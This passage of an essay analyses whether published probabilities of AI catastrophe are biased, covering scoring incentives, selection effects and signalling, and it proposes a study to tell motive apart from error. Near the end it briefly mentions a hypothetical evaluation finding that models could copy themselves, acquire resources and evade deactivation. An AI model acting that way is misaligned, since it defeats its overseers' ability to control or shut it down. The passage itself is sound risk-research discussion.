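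A constant error rate also can't explain why AI researchers gave loss of control a higher mean than AI advances in general. A narrower event can't get a higher average estimate than a broader one if both estimates are equally noisy. But answers to complicated questions may be noisier. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* notes that raising the noise for complex events lets the model reproduce the conjunction fallacy. If the correct figure for both questions were 5%, error rates of 12% for the general question and 16% for the loss-of-control question would produce the two means. However, the question with a 100-year deadline was also longer than the general one, so by this explanation its mean should have been higher too, but it was lower.

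Error explains the graduates' two answers even less well, because an error rate large enough to turn 1 in 30 million into 2% should have prevented them from giving 1 in 30 million in the other format.

### The argument that estimates are too high

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on these forecasts, and list several reasons why the numbers may be inflated.

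One is selection, since people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. According to figures quoted in a comment under Morris's post on the XPT, 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern. This makes selection a more plausible worry for the experts than for the superforecasters. But selection affects who answers, not whether each person's answers agree. Within each row of the opening table, the people on both sides of the comparison were much the same, so the signs there don't count for or against selection.

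Narayanan and Kapoor also think that stating a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. That should raise direct estimates more than estimates of individual steps, and in the within-person rows direct estimates do tend to be higher than those built from steps. But noise would produce the same pattern, as would chains that leave out routes to catastrophe. Respondents to an anonymous survey also have little to gain from signalling commitment.

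Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, because of how forecasts are scored, a forecaster who is unsure should choose the higher end of the range. Many forecasting tournaments use the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% if the event then happens, while overestimating a tiny risk barely worsens the score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the correct probability, and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

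This overstates the incentive. Suppose a forecaster thinks the correct figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the mean, 0.505%, not 1%. That is about five times 0.1%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but it is also the probability that the law of total probability requires. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards the mean, and suggest that the median might be closer to what people call a "true belief". Reporting the mean is a mistake only if the forecaster's range was wrong. Scoring also can't explain gaps in surveys that don't score their respondents, such as Froolow's.

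A forecaster who never goes below 1% is a real concern, and a coherence test can catch this habit with one questionnaire, where a track record would take a hundred million forecasts. The questionnaire could ask for the probabilities of twenty mutually exclusive events that each have a 0.01% chance, and then for the probability that any of them happens. The forecaster answers 1% every time, so the twenty separate answers add up to 20%, but the answer for all the events together is 1%.

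Another commenter on Morris's post similarly thinks that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about anything that improbable. The graduates' answers are consistent with this, although the list of examples may have pushed their odds too low.

### The argument that estimates are too low

Others in the field think the published numbers are more likely to understate the risk. They usually give two reasons, which predict inconsistencies of opposite signs.

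The first is the multiple-stage fallacy. If multiplying the steps in a chain gives too low a probability, people's direct estimates should be higher than the products of their steps, and in the three within-person rows they usually are. But every chain in those rows ends in catastrophe, so the rows can't show whether multiplying steps lowers estimates of catastrophe in particular or of any outcome at the end of a chain.

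The second reason is that researchers may fear sounding like cranks if they announce a 30% chance of human extinction, so 3% can feel like the responsible answer. If this fear lowered their direct estimates of the overall risk more than their estimates for the individual steps, the direct estimates would be lower than the products of the steps. Only one of the sixteen Good Judgment forecasters with usable answers had a noticeable gap in that direction, and it was small. But the fear could have lowered the estimates for every step along with the direct estimate, which would leave no gap.

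The social pressure may also depend on the audience. A high number may impress colleagues at an AI safety organisation but embarrass the same person in front of a university hiring committee. An average over both groups could show no lean even if the pressure affected everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention in another footnote that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out. They argue that people who call for restrictions on AI have to justify the high estimates behind them, so only upward bias needs scrutiny. This is a view about who should bear the burden of proof in politics, not evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low. A reader replied that uncertainty applies in both directions.

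### A study that could separate motive from error

A better study would ask each person for a direct estimate and for the probability of each step, with unrelated questions in between so that people don't simply multiply the steps. It would do this for an AI catastrophe and for a control risk, such as an engineered pandemic, with the same number of steps and probabilities of a similar size. If a person's signed gap is +1.0 for AI and +0.8 for the pandemic, most of the AI gap probably comes from how they handle chains of steps in general. Only the difference of +0.2 could reflect something specific to AI.

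Half of the participants, chosen at random, would get chains that end in catastrophe. The others would get chains that end in safety, in which several things must all go right. People who believe the risk is 20%, have no motive to distort it, and have a *d* of 5% would give an average direct answer of 23%. With four equal steps to catastrophe, their answers multiply to 18%, so the signed gap is +0.3. With four equal steps to safety, their answers multiply to a 66% chance of safety, which implies a 34% risk and a signed gap of −0.5. A critic who saw only one chain might accuse these people of alarmism if it ended in catastrophe, or of complacency if it ended in safety.

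To look for motive, the researchers would compare concerned forecasters with sceptical ones. They should sort people by an earlier questionnaire about attitudes to AI, which is safer than using the direct estimates they are testing. With those estimates, someone who usually says 3% but happens to write 10% that day would land in the concerned group with a positive gap already built in, which is the problem Erev and colleagues described.

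The study should also include people with different incentives, such as staff at AI companies, staff at AI safety organisations, and actuaries with no stake in the subject. These groups also differ in knowledge, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of incentives. To do that, the researchers could tell a random half of each group that their direct estimates will be published under their names, and let the other half answer anonymously.

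Before collecting any answers, the researchers would register what each explanation predicts about the gap for AI minus the gap for the control:

- If people signal loyalty to their side, publicity should raise this difference among concerned forecasters and lower it among sceptics.
- If people fear sounding alarmist, publicity should lower it in both groups.
- If the gaps come from ordinary error, publicity should make no difference.

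For a rough sample size, suppose publicity changes the difference by +0.5 among concerned forecasters and −0.5 among sceptics. The contrast between the groups is then 1.0 in log-odds. Individual gaps vary a lot, and the sixteen from Good Judgment have a standard deviation of just under 2. If a person's two gaps have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has the same standard deviation as each gap. With four groups (concerned or sceptical, public or anonymous), an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level requires

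4 × 7.85 × 2² / 1.0² ≈ 126 people per group,

or about 500 in all. The same 500 would be enough to detect a fear of alarmism that lowered everyone's difference by 0.5. If signalling were half as strong, the study would need about 2,000 people, which might be more than it could recruit among those who have thought seriously about AI risk. Two superforecasters produced nearly all of Good Judgment's average gap, so the researchers should also decide in advance how to treat extreme answers.

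Suppose every group had a gap of +0.8 in chains that end in catastrophe, whether the subject was AI or pandemics and whether the answers were public or anonymous. That would show a shared lean but give no evidence about incentives, because incentives that differ between groups can't explain a gap that is the same in all of them. More likely causes would be noise, poor conditioning or missing routes, which affect people regardless of what they stand to gain.

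Finding no gap wouldn't clear anyone of bias either. A lobbyist might believe the risk is 2%, the product of three steps at 50%, 20% and 20%, but decide that 10% would be more useful. The lobbyist could raise the steps to 80%, 35% and 36%, which multiply to about 10%, and still pass every coherence test. Someone paid to be reassuring could lower their estimates in the same way. The study can detect only motives that shift some answers more than others.

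The Forecasting Research Institute has already done part of this in its project with concerned and sceptical forecasters, which Karger described in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris. The 22 participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, although both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by then. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

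Both pairs of answers are coherent. At a constant yearly rate, the sceptics' 30% would mean a risk of about 2.7% by 2100, so they must expect most of the danger to come later. Coherence doesn't show whether their 0.1% is complacent or the other group's 25% is alarmist. A study of this size would also miss all but very large effects. With eleven people in each group and a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the groups' gaps would have to be at least 2.4 in log-odds, or a factor of eleven in the odds, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

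Participants in the project also said how certain events by 2030 would change their estimates. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They said such a conclusion would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Once it is known whether the events happened, researchers can compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. Forecasters who merely react slowly to news should change their estimates less than they predicted in both directions, while those protecting a position should do so mainly when the news goes against it.
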